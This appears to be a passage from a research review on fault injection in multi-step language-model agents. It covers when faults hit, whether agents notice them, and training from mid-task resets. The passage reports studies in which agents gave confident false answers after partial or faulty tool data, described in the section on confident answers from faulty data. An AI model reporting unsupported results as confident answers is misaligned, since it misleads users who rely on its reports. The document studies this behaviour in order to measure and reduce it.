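Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, moved a fault through a simpler system. Four language-model agents solved 120 mathematical word problems in sequence, and each agent after the first saw only the output of the one before. The fault added a bogus calculation and a line that gave a wrong answer. With the model Qwen3-14B, accuracy depended on the stage as follows:

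| Stage where the fault entered | Task of that stage | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | | 56.7% |
| 1 | Extract the facts | 20.8% |
| 2 | Set up the calculation | 20.0% |
| 3 | Compute the answer | 32.5% |
| 4 | Format the answer | 1.7% |

The damage does not rise or fall steadily with depth. The effect of the fault at stage 4 is the easiest to explain, because no later agent could correct the answer. At stage 3, the real calculation might have remained beside the false answer, allowing the last agent to sometimes choose correctly, but the experiment didn't test this.

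The results for stages 1 and 2 differ by only one problem, while repeating other conditions in the study changed the results on up to four. Bu and colleagues describe the stage figures as exploratory and apply no statistical test to them. The figures come from one model and one kind of fault, so the exact order of the stages may not hold for others. They still show that a late fault can be either the mildest or the worst, depending on what the remaining stages do.

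### Recovering lost information

Bu and colleagues propose that recovery depends on *re-derivability*, which is how much of its required information a stage can rebuild from the original problem. In their strict pipeline, the second agent receives only the first agent's message, so it has nothing to compare a wrong message with.

To test the idea, they kept the fault at stage 1 and showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

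| Later agents that saw the problem | Solved with the fault | Solved without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% |

Most of the recovery came from showing the problem to the agent immediately after the fault. Across the four models, showing the problem to all three agents raised accuracy under the fault by 23 to 39 points.

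The extra words in the prompt do not explain this. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B solved 19% of the faulty cases. Its accuracy rose steadily as they revealed more words, reaching 60% when the whole problem was visible.

An added inspector also needed to see the original problem. On two of the models, an inspector that could not see it changed none of the pipeline's results, while one that could raised accuracy by 61 and 58 points. On the other two models, an inspector that could not see the problem lowered the accuracy of fault-free pipelines by 19 and 13 points.

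The paper's title goes further than these results. Seeing the problem helped Qwen3-14B by 39 points under the fault, but it also helped by 30 points when there was no fault. The 9-point difference has a 95% interval from −2.5 to 20.8, so much of that model's gain may have come from fixing a badly designed pipeline. The additional benefit under a fault was clearer on two other models, and on all four when Bu and colleagues used a three-stage pipeline. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fault did no detectable damage in the original pipeline, so there was little to recover from.

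The experiment also varied access to the problem only for faults at stage 1. Re-derivability plausibly makes some faults easier to repair, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for the differences between stages.

For a single agent, the damage from a fault can depend on whether the agent can recover the lost information, as well as on how early the fault occurs. A booking agent can recover a lost fare at almost any point before payment by looking it up again. It may be unable to recover a customer's request for a ground-floor room if its notes have replaced the original message and the customer has gone offline. An early fault that removes the request from the notes could then do more damage than a late fault that loses the fare, even though the agent has more steps left to repair it.

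However, an agent can miss a fault even when it has the information to detect it. In another example from SciARP, a literature summary gives 6.12 as the maximum gene-expression change in a study. The maximum in the agent's own data is 4.80, and the agent can read that value throughout the task, but it reports 6.12. The contradiction faults provide broader evidence, because they lowered accuracy by 44 to 53 points even though each one conflicts with something already established in the run.

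### Whether the truth comes out in time

He and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent could discover a fault and whether it did so in a particular run. Their benchmark, *SSCBench*, includes a fault only if the agent could use ordinary tool calls to get evidence of the fault before first using the affected fact. They then check whether the agent in each run got that evidence before the first use, after it, or not at all. They tested five agent set-ups in 1,191 faulty runs of retail and airline tasks.

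Evidence has to contradict the false statement to count as a warning, and related information may not be enough. Suppose an order record shows the wrong version of a product. The shop's catalogue lists the valid versions, but the agent can use it to detect the error only once it knows which entry belongs to that order. Counting every visit to the catalogue as a missed warning would make the agent look more careless than it was.

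The faults in *SSCBench* also differ in how the agent can detect them. A fault that moves a trip's return date before the outbound flight creates a contradiction within a single record. If an airline tool reports a change that it hasn't made, the agent has to read the reservation again to find out. A delay in noticing the first fault suggests inattention, but a delay in noticing the second may mean only that the agent had no reason to look.

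Moving a fault can change when the agent sees evidence of it. In the booking task, nothing contradicts a false fare injected at step 2 until the second lookup, whereas one injected at step 18 conflicts with the true fare already in the context. The agent can recognise the late fault at once but has fewer steps left to repair it. An experiment comparing these two faults would therefore measure the effects of evidence timing and remaining steps together.

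This may partly explain why results on timing differ between tasks. A late fault contradicts nothing in a task where the agent collects facts and seldom returns to them, but when the agent checks the same records repeatedly, later faults conflict with more of the evidence it has already seen.

### Faults that never fire, and faults that keep firing

An experiment also has to deliver the faults it schedules. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected errors, delays and wrong results between agents and their tools. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They took the mix of faults from problems reported in 1,774 public software projects, then ran 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks.

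No fault fired in 55 (12.2%) of the 450 runs that were due to receive faults. In at least 17 of those 55 runs, the agent made no tool call. One of these agents, given a unit-conversion task, did the conversions itself.

The average task-completion score, out of 10, fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with the fault schedule, a drop of 60%. Excluding runs in which no fault fired, the drop was 67%. The 60% drop measures the effect of assigning a run to the schedule. The 67% drop is closer to the effect of encountering a fault, but, as in Kraishan's experiment, the agents' choices partly determine which runs remain.

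Unequal exposure is a greater problem when comparing early and late faults. Almost every run reaches step 2, but some finish, stall or take another route before step 18. If 98% of runs reach the early fault, 70% reach the late one, and each fault ruins half the runs that reach it, the early fault will ruin 49% of all runs and the late one 35%. Dropping the unexposed runs removes this gap, but the late group then contains only runs that got as far as step 18.

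The persistence of a fault can confound timing with the number of faults. Iannillo and colleagues used three kinds of schedule:

- A *permanent* fault, once active, affects every later call that matches its rule.
- A *transient* fault affects one call and then ends.
- An *intermittent* fault alternates between active and inactive over a series of calls.

The fault mix was based on reported problems, so 91.3% of its weight went to permanent faults, 8.0% to intermittent ones and less than 1% to transient ones. The paper notes that public reports overrepresent lasting, repeatable problems, and it treats the mix as a stress test.

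A permanent fault in the fare lookup that starts at step 2 affects both of the booking agent's lookups, while one that starts at step 18 affects only the second, so the earlier fault also disrupts more calls. The difference grows if the agent retries, since each retry adds a step to the run and another fault to the count. A long run may then have many faults both because it had more calls to disrupt and because the faults made it longer. Comparing runs with many faults to runs with few would partly compare agents that retry with agents that give up.

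Two runs with the same random seed can receive different faults, because the injector's choices also depend on the agent's history of tool calls. One extra call can shift every fault that follows.

In a separate SciARP experiment, raising the number of misleading methods from one to three increased the average loss from 44.8 points to 72.5. This increase was far larger than the effect of moving a single fault. Three independent faults of that strength would have caused a loss of about 80 points, so the extra faults did not amplify one another.

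### How to make a fair comparison

A fair test of timing on the booking task could take clean runs that reach step 18 and restart each from just before step 2 and just before step 18, with and without the fault. Every scheduled fault then occurs, and both positions use the same set of tasks. Comparing faulty continuations with clean ones from the same state also removes the advantage of runs that had already gone well by step 18.

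The fault has to be the same in both cases, with the same tool, the same false value, one affected call and no change to the underlying reservation data. If the tester wants to study a lasting outage, it should affect the same number of calls in each case, even if this means ending the early outage before the second lookup.

The agent should also have access to the same evidence against the fault in both the early and late runs. The simplest way to arrange this is to falsify a fact that the agent has not seen before and will not see again unless it checks. Nothing in the context then contradicts either fault at first, and the same tool call can expose either one. The tester should record whether the agent made that call before it used the false value.

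It also helps to equalise how many times later steps use the value. A fare that determines the hotel, the transfers and the payment can do more damage than one that affects only the payment. A tester could choose a detail that the agent needs only once, such as the airport terminal for the confirmation message, and supply it early in half of the runs and late in the other half. Because the number of uses is the same, any difference would then come from the delay and the work in between.

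In an ordinary comparison of early and late faults, the agent necessarily has less time to repair the late one. The tester can measure how much this matters by giving some agents extra steps after the late fault. If the extra steps remove the difference, too little time for repair was probably the cause. If the late fault still does more harm, the tester should look for another explanation, such as the longer context.

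Both positions need the same measure of success, preferably task completion. Scores for individual steps should cover the same number of steps after each fault. A tester would need about 780 independent runs at each position to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one for misleading methods at the usual 5% significance level. This estimate treats the figures for misleading methods, 30.6% and 37.3%, as failure rates. Pairing the runs by task could reduce the number needed, but repeating a few tasks many times would not show whether the result applies to other tasks.

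## Controlled experiments: whether language-model agents notice errors in a long context

An agent can learn to recover from a fault only if it can notice that something is wrong. To notice a false fare at step 18 of the booking task, the agent has to compare it with something else in a context that already holds seventeen steps. Most experiments on noticing faults use short runs, and most experiments on long contexts use simple synthetic tasks, so conclusions about late faults in long runs have to draw on both.

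### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, with at most one fault per trial. Three of the four fault types (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth let the call succeed but corrupted its result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model that was not told whether the trial contained a fault judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

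| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three explicit errors call for different responses, but agents noticed them equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel more than to the content of a result. Timing doesn't explain the gap between timeouts and corrupted results, because both usually occurred at step 2.

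As a rough correction for false alarms, we can assume that agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of faulty trials regardless of the fault. On that assumption, they noticed about 88% of explicit errors and 44% of wrong values.

The baseline for the last column is only 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Corrupted results barely changed the final state, even though agents often missed them, because a wrong value may affect what the agent reports without affecting what it does. For example, a booking agent could misstate the baggage allowance and still book the right flight.

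Silent faults did much more damage in ToolMaze, a benchmark that *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran on nine models. Each of its 400 tasks has a clean version and four faulty ones. The prompt included a warning that tools might fail. The next table shows how often agents recovered after meeting the fault, averaged over the models.

| | Fault affects one call | Fault is permanent |
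|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

The two studies define recovery differently. In ToolMaze, the agent has to repeat the call, find another route or, if no route exists, stop. It has little reason to do any of these unless it suspects the result is wrong. Kraishan compares final states, which can match even if the agent suspected nothing. Training that rewards only the final state could therefore reward an agent that never noticed the fault.

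Increasing model size may not solve the problem. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on clean tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. The models also differ in ways other than size, so the ratio between the two gains is uncertain.

### Confident answers from faulty data

Kaynar and colleagues compared agents' final answers with known correct ones. They used 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and scheduled a fault in 2,100 runs. The results were:

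| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Confident false answer | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Reported failure or gave no result | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but gave confident false answers more than three times as often. Counting only correct answers would make the two agents look similar.

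The rate of false answers also depended on the type of fault. It was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the system denied permission. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that fault type matters more than the model, but in their analysis fault type explains only about 6% of the variation in false answers and the model about 4%.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the content of a faulty tool result matters. The researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the injection point and the fault's persistence the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

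In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported a total of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues class this as fabrication, although the agent invented nothing. It could have avoided the mistake only by checking whether the table was complete, and nothing in the tool's reply suggested a problem.

Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying prevents false answers, because a partial result is not a visible failure. Runs with that fault therefore tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. When the researchers instead counted repeats of the call that returned faulty data, 91% of agents had repeated it at most once, which left too few others to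 show whether repeating it more often helps.

### Reasoning and instructions to check

Written reasoning helps an agent catch faulty data. When Kaynar and colleagues made the same agents act without it, the share of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

Kraishan's results seem to suggest the opposite. He compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. However, these are different models, not one model with and without reasoning. The measure also depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as missing it.

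General instructions did little against silent faults. Kraishan asked two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and their detection of corrupted results went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. This reduced false answers after explicit errors but not after partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an instruction to be honest can't help an agent that believes the data is complete.

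### Noticing an error further back

These fault experiments provide little evidence about long contexts. Kraishan's runs stopped after 15 tool calls, and most of the faults came early. Kaynar and colleagues allowed 20 steps, and Zhu and colleagues allowed 25.

The best-known evidence on position comes from retrieval. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the context. Models generally did best when the document was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

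Those models are now old. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites studies from 2025 in which performance still fell as the input grew longer, even when the added text was only blank space. Because those studies concern length, they don't show how much an item's position matters in current models.

Serval's own experiment offers some evidence about distance. Qwen3-8B, working without written reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it wrote a running count and added two numbers, unless it had seen the record's code before, in which case it had to mark a duplicate instead of adding. In the second half of the run, it missed:

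- 4 of 100 duplicates whose original was 5 or 40 steps back
- 20 of 80 whose original was 150 steps back
- 8 of 80 whose original was 300 steps back

The model missed duplicates more often when the original was further back, but the miss rate did not rise steadily with distance. The originals 300 steps back were all in the first quarter of the run, while many of those 150 steps back were nearer the middle. This would fit the older retrieval result, but other explanations are possible, and the figures come from one small model.

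The model also raised more false alarms in the second half, wrongly marking 39 of 3,740 new codes as duplicates, compared with 1 of 3,860 in the first half. A tester who measured only how often an agent reports a problem could mistake such a rise for better detection of late faults, so each position needs its own fault-free baseline.

### The same error in a different message

An agent can also respond differently to the same error depending on how it arrives. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models. The right action was to repeat the call after a temporary failure and to stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

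Their first study left the error in the tool's reply or removed the failed call and its reply and restated the error in the user's message. Each version came with or without one sentence of guidance on what to do next. The table shows how often two of the models took the right action:

| How the error arrived | Qwen3-8B, temporary failure | Qwen3-8B, permanent failure | Llama-3.1-8B, permanent failure |
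|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool's reply | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| In the tool's reply, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 10% |
| In the user's message | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| In the user's message, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B never retried after a temporary failure when the error was in the tool's reply, and always retried when the error was in the user's message. But without guidance, putting the error in the user's message also made it retry some permanent failures.

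Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after permanent failures, even with stronger wording. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the context and a new user message after it gave the guidance. Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the original error, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the failed call kept and the new message added. For most other models, keeping or removing the failed call made little difference.

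Because the guidance states the right action, these scores measure how well a model follows guidance and don't show that it diagnosed the fault. The error was also the latest event in every case, so the experiment gives no evidence about how far back an agent can notice an error.

Woo and colleagues then built software that detects explicit errors and adds the guidance automatically. It raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. There was less to gain on those tasks because timeouts and renamed parameters had barely changed the final state in Kraishan's own trials, and the software gave no guidance when a tool was missing.

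Whether a model corrects an error also depends on where the error appears to come from. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Woo et al., 2026) presented the same false claim, word for word, as the model's own thought, a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was not presented as their own thought. If this also holds for tool faults, a booking agent may be more likely to question a false fare when a tool first returns it than after repeating the fare in its own reasoning.

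### Self-conditioning

An error that the agent misses can also make its later work less reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that maps words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

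This decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every planted answer was correct, so length had some effect. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will tend to follow a series of mistakes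 with more mistakes.

Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which protects a model from its past errors but doesn't mean it noticed them.

Gemma3 12B also kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. Limiting the context is easy in the running-total task because the model needs only the last total and the next word. If the booking agent could see only its last five steps, it would lose the false fare from step 2, but it might also lose the customer's budget and any evidence that the fare was wrong.

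The planted errors were the model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a wrong tool result has the same effect. A single false fare may cause little self-conditioning. If it causes one mistake in 17 steps, only about 6% of the agent's history is wrong by step 18. Self-conditioning is more likely to matter when an early fault causes a series of mistakes.

### A wrong value that persists

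Serval's running count isolates a different problem, in which the model counts correctly from a wrong number. Without interference, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers, at about step 100, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, although the correct sequence was still in its context. Sinha and colleagues would have scored each of those later steps as correct.

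When Serval put the right count before every later message, the model corrected itself in all 20 runs, usually within one step. This shows that the model could use the right value when it was nearby in the context, but not that a single correction would be enough, since the reminder came at every step.

When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its additions remained about as accurate as before. Long, irrelevant hotel listings might similarly disrupt the booking agent's running budget while leaving each price comparison correct. A tester who scored only the comparisons would miss the budget errors.

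### Moving one error through the context

None of these experiments varies only the position of a single tool error in an agent's context. The effect of position on whether the agent notices the error is therefore inferred from retrieval and synthetic tasks.

A direct test could use a recorded booking run of 100 steps. The tester would insert the same false fare at step 5, 50 or 95, rearrange unrelated steps to keep the length constant, and always give the true fare in the latest tool result. The agent would then decide whether to pay. To measure false alarms, the tester would also run versions with the correct fare in each position.

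If the false fare is at step 5 of the recording, the next 94 steps show an agent that never questioned it, and this silence may make the model more likely to accept the fare. A false fare at step 95 is followed by only a few such steps. The tester could reduce the problem by using steps in which the agent had no reason to mention the fare, but would still need live runs to find out whether the agent notices the fault when it first appears.

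## Training experiments that start agents in the middle of a task

An agent can practise recovering from a late fault only in runs that reach it. Suppose that in a 100-step version of the booking task, the agent receives a false fare at step 90. If the trainer compares eight runs, as in GRPO, and starts each from the beginning, the agent takes 800 steps, only 80 of them after the fault. If the trainer instead saves the state just after the fault and runs eight continuations from it, the agent takes 90 + 8 × 10 = 170 steps.

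Sharing the first part of the run (the *prefix*) among G runs saves (G − 1) × p steps when the fault is at step p. With eight runs, that is 630 steps for a fault at step 90, but only 70 for a fault at step 10. Sharing saves even more if the agent often fails early. At a 1% risk of a fatal error per step, only about 40% of runs get through step 90. The trainer would need about 20 attempts on average to get eight runs that reach the late fault, but only two or three to get one usable prefix.

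Sharing a prefix also rules out the agent's earlier choices as an explanation for differences in reward between the continuations. But eight continuations of one booking offer less variety than eight separate bookings, and the agent may learn a response that suits only that booking. Four prefixes with eight continuations each would take 680 steps, still fewer than eight full runs.

A *reset* starts an agent from a stored intermediate state. A *reverse curriculum* uses resets to start training near the end of a task, then moves the starting point earlier. Researchers developed these methods for tasks in which agents rarely earn any reward, and most of the experiments involve no faults.

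### Working outwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots that received a reward only when they reached a goal, such as placing a tight-fitting ring on a peg. From a distant start, a robot would almost never succeed by chance. The method needs one example of the finished state and repeats four steps:

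1. Start the robot at the goal, or at a useful start from the previous round, and let it take 50 random actions. Repeat until there are 10,000 states to choose from.
2. Draw 200 of these states and add 100 useful starts from earlier rounds, so that the robot doesn't forget what it has learned.
3. Train the robot from these starts.
4. Keep the starts from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

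The comparison method drew its starts evenly from the whole region around the goal. It reached the goal about 10% of the time in the ring task and 2% in a task where the robot had to insert and turn a key. Nearly all these successes came from positions where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. The reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant positions. When Florensa and colleagues left out step 4 and expanded from every start, the robots learned more slowly but still did better than with the comparison method.

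Taking random actions from the goal can generate earlier starting points only if the task is largely reversible. A robot can lift a ring off a peg, but a booking agent can't undo a non-refundable payment. Random tool calls would also rarely produce a sensible half-finished booking, so the booking agent's starting points have to come from recorded runs.

### Moving back along a recorded solution

Salimans and Chen (2018) started an agent near the end of a single recorded demonstration and moved the starting point back as training went on. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that if a task needs N correct steps, the time to learn it can grow in proportion to N instead of exponentially. An agent that guesses between two options at each of 20 steps succeeds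 about once in a million attempts. If it learns the last step first, then the one before it, and so on, it needs about two guesses per step, or 40 in all.

A language model has less to gain from a reverse curriculum because it seldom guesses at random. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes about 12% of 20-step tasks, so it receives some reward without one. For such a model, resets may be more useful for practising chosen steps with little compute.

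Xi and colleagues cut correct worked solutions at five or six points. The model received the text up to a cut, wrote the rest, and earned its main reward for a correct final answer. Training reinforced only the text after the cut. They tried training in strictly reverse order, completing the latest cuts before moving to earlier ones, and also tried mixing all the cuts throughout training.

On eight reasoning tasks, the mixed version raised Llama2-7B's average accuracy by 4.1 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning and by 5.4 points over training the model to imitate the solutions. The strict reverse order was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy dropped sharply when training moved to a new cut. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model became too specialised in the easy problems it saw first.

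These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from Llama2-7B, an old, small model, on tasks that didn't involve calling tools over many steps. Work from 2026 deals with agents that edit files and operate computers, and resetting them to the middle of a task is much harder than supplying half a solution as text.

### Mixing ordinary starts with critical states

The question of which starting points to use also arises when an agent has learned a task but stopped improving. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues continue training such agents from a mixture of ordinary starts and critical states. To choose a critical state, the method records a run of the existing agent and uses a mask network to find the most critical state in that run. It then starts the agent there. The method also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

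The table shows final rewards on four simulated applications, where higher is better. In the "jump-start" method, an existing agent plays the first part of the run, then a learning agent takes over.

| Further training | Driving | Network defence | Cryptocurrency mining | Malware evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | −23.6 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary starts | 13.4 | −23.6 | 14.9 | 49.3 |
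| Jump-start | 11.3 | −23.0 | 14.9 | 43.1 |
| Critical states only | 7.6 | −27.0 | 14.5 | 50.1 |
| Ordinary starts and random states | 11.7 | −25.9 | 15.1 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary starts and critical states | 17.0 | −20.0 | 16.6 | 57.5 |

In driving and network defence, training only from critical states made the agent perform worse than no further training did. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a narrow set of situations. Using critical states for 25% or 50% of starts worked best.

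The last two rows differ only in how the researchers chose the intermediate states, so they are fairly direct evidence that the choice of step can affect what an agent learns. The timed attacks on fixed agents could not show this. The effect was not always large. The difference was about one standard deviation in malware evasion and less than 1% of the reward on three of four simulated robots.

Cheng and colleagues note that resetting an agent to a critical step can also waste practice if the agent already takes the best action there. A trainer could check this by first measuring how often the agent succeeds from that state.

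### Adding a fault to the stored state

None of these training experiments put an injected fault in the starting state, but the method is easy to adapt:

1. Record successful runs of the current agent and save its state after every step.
2. Choose a late state, inject a fault into the next tool result, and save the state again.
3. Run a group of continuations and reinforce the successful ones, updating the model only on what it wrote after the fault.
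4. Once the agent recovers reliably, move the fault to an earlier step, but keep some late faults and complete fault-free runs in the mixture.
5. Test the agent on complete runs from the beginning, with faults at several steps.

Moving the fault earlier doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. In an ordinary reverse curriculum, an earlier start leaves more work to do. With a fault, it also leaves more time for repair, which is why the latest faults were the hardest in the repair model. Ordering faults by the agent's measured success rate would be safer than ordering them by position. The 10% to 90% success range that Florensa and colleagues used does this automatically.

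The trainer also needs a comparison group that practises from the same saved states without the fault. Otherwise, better performance after a late fault might come from extra practice at paying and confirming bookings. A second group, trained with the same number of faults at early steps, would show whether placing the faults late helped.

### What happens when agents resume from an earlier step

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested how much a later start can help an agent, without training it. They took 83 runs in which EvoCUA-32B, a model trained to operate a computer, had failed a task from the OSWorld benchmark. A language model marked the step where each run first went wrong. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions to reach one of four starting points:

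- the beginning of the task
- the step just before the marked error
- a randomly chosen earlier step
- an earlier step recommended by a language model

The agent made five attempts from each point. Bang and colleagues measured how often at least one of the first k attempts succeeded, for k from one to five. The agent did better from every later starting point than from the beginning, though the difference shrank as it had more attempts. Even starting from the random step helped, so a restart can be useful when the exact location of the error is unknown.

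*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. Its system lets a stuck agent return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice and keep notes from the abandoned attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini solved more tasks this way than by carrying on or by restarting from the beginning with notes.

Agents can't practice recovery from these restarts because the restarts remove the error. For a second experiment, Bang and colleagues created starting states that come after an error. They replayed each successful run three times and kept the roughly 64% that succeeded every time. At a chosen step, they instructed the agent to go off course, usually for one action, and then tested whether it could return to the earlier state.

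Without an instruction to go back, even the strongest agents seldom did, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions and a picture of the earlier state raised the average success rate by about 18 percentage points. Models trained specifically to operate computers gained less than general ones. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back, but other differences between the models could explain the gap.

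The test is also stricter than recovery on a real task, because an agent that corrects its mistake and continues may complete the task without restoring the earlier screen. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 27% of the time when allowed two steps but only 6% when allowed ten. A trainer who wants successful bookings should reward the booking, unless returning to the earlier state matters in itself.

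Bang and colleagues propose training agents on faulty states paired with the actions that correct them, but leave this to future work. Their test data already contain much of what such training would need: a faulty state, the earlier state to restore, and a sequence of actions known to complete the task from there.

### Prefixes that the agent would not produce

Stored prefixes can come from a stronger model, a person or an older version of the agent. Suppose a stronger model completes the first 90 steps of the booking task and keeps a list of every fare it has seen. The agent in training then takes over, encounters a false fare and learns to check the list. If it never makes such a list in its own runs, what it learned will help it little.

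The opposite problem occurs when the stored runs miss the states that a good agent would visit. Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical bound for their method, in which the remaining gap between the trained agent and the best possible one is at most proportional to

Cε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε limits how much the trained agent could still gain, on average, from one better action. C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the best agent visits a state to how often the stored runs that supply the starting points visit it. If the best agent spends 10% of its steps in a state that accounts for 0.1% of the steps in the stored runs, C is at least 100, and the bound guarantees very little.

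Taking starting states from the agent's own recent runs avoids most of the first problem but can make the second worse, because a weak agent produces few good late states. A trainer could begin with demonstrations and replace them with the agent's own runs as it improves. The trainer could also run the agent from the start of the task to measure how often it reaches similar states without help.

### Restoring the context, files and processes together

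By step 90, a coding agent may have edited files, installed a package and started a test server. If the trainer restores the files but not the server, the agent's next request fails, and it faces a second fault that nobody planned. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, compare what common ways of saving a run preserve when the agent works in a container, an isolated software environment:

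| Method | Model's context | Files | Running processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the run | Yes | No | No |
| Git version control | No | Partly | No |
| Snapshot of the container's files | No | Yes | No |
| Process checkpoint | No | No | Yes |
| Belayer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Combining the other methods works only if all the copies come from the same step. Belayer waits until an action has finished, pauses the container, and copies its files and processes. It marks the checkpoint as usable only when both copies are complete, then pairs it with the model's context from that step. To restore the run, it creates a fresh container, installs the files and restarts the processes. It tries to make the copies while the model is writing its next response, because the container is idle then.

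Zhou and colleagues built Belayer to protect training from accidental crashes, but resetting an agent to the middle of a task requires the same kind of checkpoint. In their main test of correctness, they interrupted scripted sequences of six actions at random moments. All 593 interrupted runs ended with the same files and process state as an uninterrupted run, though only 530 resumed from a checkpoint. The other 63 started over because no checkpoint was ready. The scripts were short, so it is less certain that the result would hold for a 100-step run with many programs open.

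Checkpoints also saved time. When containers had a 1% chance of crashing at each step, restarting crashed runs from the beginning lengthened the run-generation stage by 48.7% on average, compared with 1.5% for Belayer.

Mistakes in restoration can change what the agent does next. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that was changing a document's font when an imperfect restoration left a terminal window covering the font menu. The agent acted as if the menu were still open. In training, an agent could handle the injected fault correctly but receive no credit because a restoration mistake made it fail the continuation.

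Neither Belayer nor AgentRewind can undo changes in an outside service. If eight continuations of the booking task share a real airline account, the first may buy the last seat and leave the other seven with an unintended fault. Each continuation needs its own simulated airline, with the reservation database saved and restored along with the rest of the task's state.

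## Training experiments with injected faults, and how to keep those faults recoverable

Resets can bring an agent to a late step, but the trainer still has to choose which fault to inject there. An adversary rewarded only for making the agent fail would choose a fault that no agent could recover from. In the booking task, it could make the payment service fail on every call, and the agent would learn almost nothing from that.

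### Why the agent has to succeed sometimes

As noted earlier, GRPO gives no signal when every attempt at a task earns the same reward. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, give the score of attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

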